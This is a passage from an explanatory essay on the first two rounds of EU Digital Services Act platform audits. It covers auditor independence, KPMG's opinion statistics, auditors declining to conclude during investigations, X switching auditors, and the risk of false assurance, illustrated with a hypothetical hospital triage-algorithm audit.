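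The rules give these auditors a stronger position than Kostenko's. The platform must give them access to all relevant data and to its premises. They need proven technical competence. They can't have sold the platform related services in the year before the audit, and they must promise not to do so in the year after it. They also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. But *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) points out that the platform still chooses and pays them.

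For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. When the overall opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend measures. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists the next steps as corrective measures, an implementation report and a new evaluation. The platform has one month to write the implementation report. It may reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes any alternative measures.

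KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms covered, so it has an interest in making the audit system look good.

| | Reports of late 2024 | Reports of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
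| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Almost all the required audits took place. Of the 25 services that had to be audited in 2025, only Temu and XNXX had published no report by December. One likely reason for the contrast with New York is that the Commission names each platform that needs an audit, while New York employers decide whether the law covers their tools. A register of high-risk systems could identify which systems need audits under Kostenko's law, but only if somebody other than the developer decided which systems to list.

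Auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion in 2025, even though they judged only 6% of duties negatively. This is because a few failed duties are enough to make the overall opinion negative. The most common failure was in telling people promptly what the platform had decided about content they had reported and how to challenge the decision, a duty on which 43% of opinions were negative.

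### Why auditors declined to reach an opinion

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, lists 14 provisions on which the accounting firm EY gave no conclusion for Facebook, including those on assessing and reducing risks to society. KPMG did the same for six provisions in its TikTok audit. EY argued that the Commission, which was already investigating the platforms, might hold important evidence that the auditors had not seen.

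An industry group that includes the large accounting firms had recommended this approach. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that another motive was to avoid the legal claims an auditor could face after approving a platform that the Commission later punishes.

The firms have a point, because an auditor should be less confident when somebody else holds relevant documents, but she can still report what her own evidence shows and state its limits. Holznagel finds nothing in article 37 that allows auditors to skip a duty that is under investigation, and EY itself reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. If the auditor of a triage system followed the same policy, patients would lose the independent check just when the regulator began to suspect a problem. Kostenko's text doesn't address this, but a legislature could solve it with one sentence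 requiring the audit to continue during an investigation.

Other gaps were unrelated to investigations. KPMG reports that auditors of the online shop Zalando lacked enough evidence for some opinions. In its report on YouTube, EY stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms because they may not work as intended and may contain biases, but these risks seem to be a reason to test them.

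Auditors also avoided interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Meta therefore largely set the standard for its own audit. If the triage company could define an "acceptable" wait as anything under four hours, the woman's three-hour wait would pass.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how the first-round auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok checked the same three areas: recommender systems, advertising to minors and the use of sensitive data in advertising. It found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors worked under a standard derived from financial auditing, which relies on inspecting documents, interviewing staff, watching procedures and repeating some of them. These checks suit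 financial records better than a system that responds differently to every user.

Earlier research that Solarova and colleagues cite shows why a platform's own explanations are a poor substitute for testing. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that each video had an explanation would have missed this. Solarova and colleagues therefore want auditors to create simulated users and observe what the algorithm shows those users.

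### X replaces its auditor

The social network X hired FTI Consulting for its first audit. FTI judged whether X had met the duties that the Commission was investigating, and gave negative opinions on how X assessed and reduced risks to society. Among other failings, X couldn't produce a separate assessment of data-related risks that it had claimed to have.

According to Albert, X refused to carry out the recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might interpret them differently. For the second round, X hired BDO, which followed the industry guidance and reached no conclusion where an investigation was open. AliExpress was the only other platform to change auditors between the rounds.

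X may have had other reasons for the change, and the Act allows it. But the change affects how to read the overall numbers. KPMG's three shares for individual duties add up to 100%, so they evidently leave out duties without a conclusion. Suppose auditors fail 10 of 100 duties in one year, and in the next they fail five of those ten again and decline to judge the other five. The negative share falls from 10% to 5 in 95, or about 5%, although no company has fixed anything. KPMG found no negative opinions on individual duties for X in the second round.

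The second round also included four new services, one of which, Stripchat, passed its audit on every duty. So part of the apparent improvement comes from changes in who was audited and by whom. KPMG's figures don't show how large that part is.

### Enforcement and repairs

By January 2026, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, according to KPMG. Three investigations had ended, two with binding commitments from the platform and one with a fine. TikTok, for example, committed to clearer labels on paid content and a public archive of advertisements (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*).

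The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for breaching transparency duties. The breaches included faults in its advertising archive and a verification badge that misled users. The Commission had opened its case in December 2023, about a year before the first audit reports appeared, so the audits can't have prompted it. They may have supplied evidence later, but Albert notes that the Commission bases such decisions on its own findings.

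Some systems did change. Several platforms stopped showing advertisements to minors altogether to avoid the risk of breaking the ban on targeting them with personal profiles. Others added contact points or more languages partway through the audit year. The share of negative opinions on the rules for recommender systems fell from 13–25%, depending on the rule, to zero, but the share on the duty to notify people of decisions rose from 15% to 43%. Wikipedia went from being the only service with no negative opinions to having the highest share of them.

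The improvements are hard to credit to the audits, because the platforms also faced new legal duties, investigations and bad press. A platform might have stopped advertising to minors even without an audit. Stricter auditing could also explain some of the worse results. KPMG found short-term corrections in the handling of reports about illegal content, but limited evidence that they last.

A legislature that wanted a better answer could introduce its audits in stages. For example, 20 of the 40 hospitals, chosen by lot, could have their use of the triage system audited this year, and the other 20 next year. If the average wait for women with chest pain fell by 20 minutes in the first group and by 8 minutes in the second, the audits would probably account for about 12 minutes of the first group's improvement. This wouldn't work for audits of the software itself, because a repaired version would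 reach all 40 hospitals at once.

### False assurance

Critics worry that weak audits do more harm than no audits. A hospital that trusts a clean report may stop doing its own checks on how a triage system ranks patients. Suppose one in five triage systems has a serious fault, and auditors pass every sound one. If a careful audit passes only 10% of the faulty systems, a system that passes has a 2% chance of a serious fault. If a careless audit passes 90% of them, the chance is 18%, close to the 20% for unaudited systems. The danger is that a buyer mistakes the careless audit for a careful one and believes the risk is 2%.

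The charge fits some of the platform audits' good results better than their overall opinions, most of which were negative. Recommender systems, for example, received no negative opinions in 2025, but those opinions are about whether platforms explain the main factors behind their recommendations and offer an option without profiling. A reader might conclude that the algorithms are safe, but a platform can meet both requirements and still recommend videos about eating disorders to a teenager.

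Defenders reply that nobody had done such audits before. A Commission official told MLex that auditors had carried out the first round "diligently" and that many companies were already correcting themselves. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* called the published assessments and audits a step forward in accountability. Even Holznagel, a severe critic, found useful disclosures. For instance, Facebook takes "timely" handling of a complaint to mean 72 hours and counts a user as a frequent offender only after seven violations in a year. Regulators can now challenge those definitions.

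Zornetta's study of 19 first-round reports also supports the defenders. The auditors found significant discrepancies in how platforms carried out their transparency duties, so even imperfect audits showed that the companies' own reports needed checking.

This reply depends on later rounds getting better, and the second round only partly supports it. Platforms had more organised risk assessments, and most auditors included a table of their opinions on each duty. But auditors still described their testing inconsistently and withheld conclusions during investigations. In September 2026, *Click, Branch, Audit* noted that methods for assessing risks to society under the Act were still missing. Without a shared method, more rounds can make auditors faster but no better at finding faults.

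A legislature can reduce the risk of false assurance without waiting for better methods by requiring every report to begin with a list of what the auditor didn't test and why. A hospital choosing a triage system would then see, for example, that the auditor hadn't compared men and women with the same symptoms, and could ask for that test before signing the contract.
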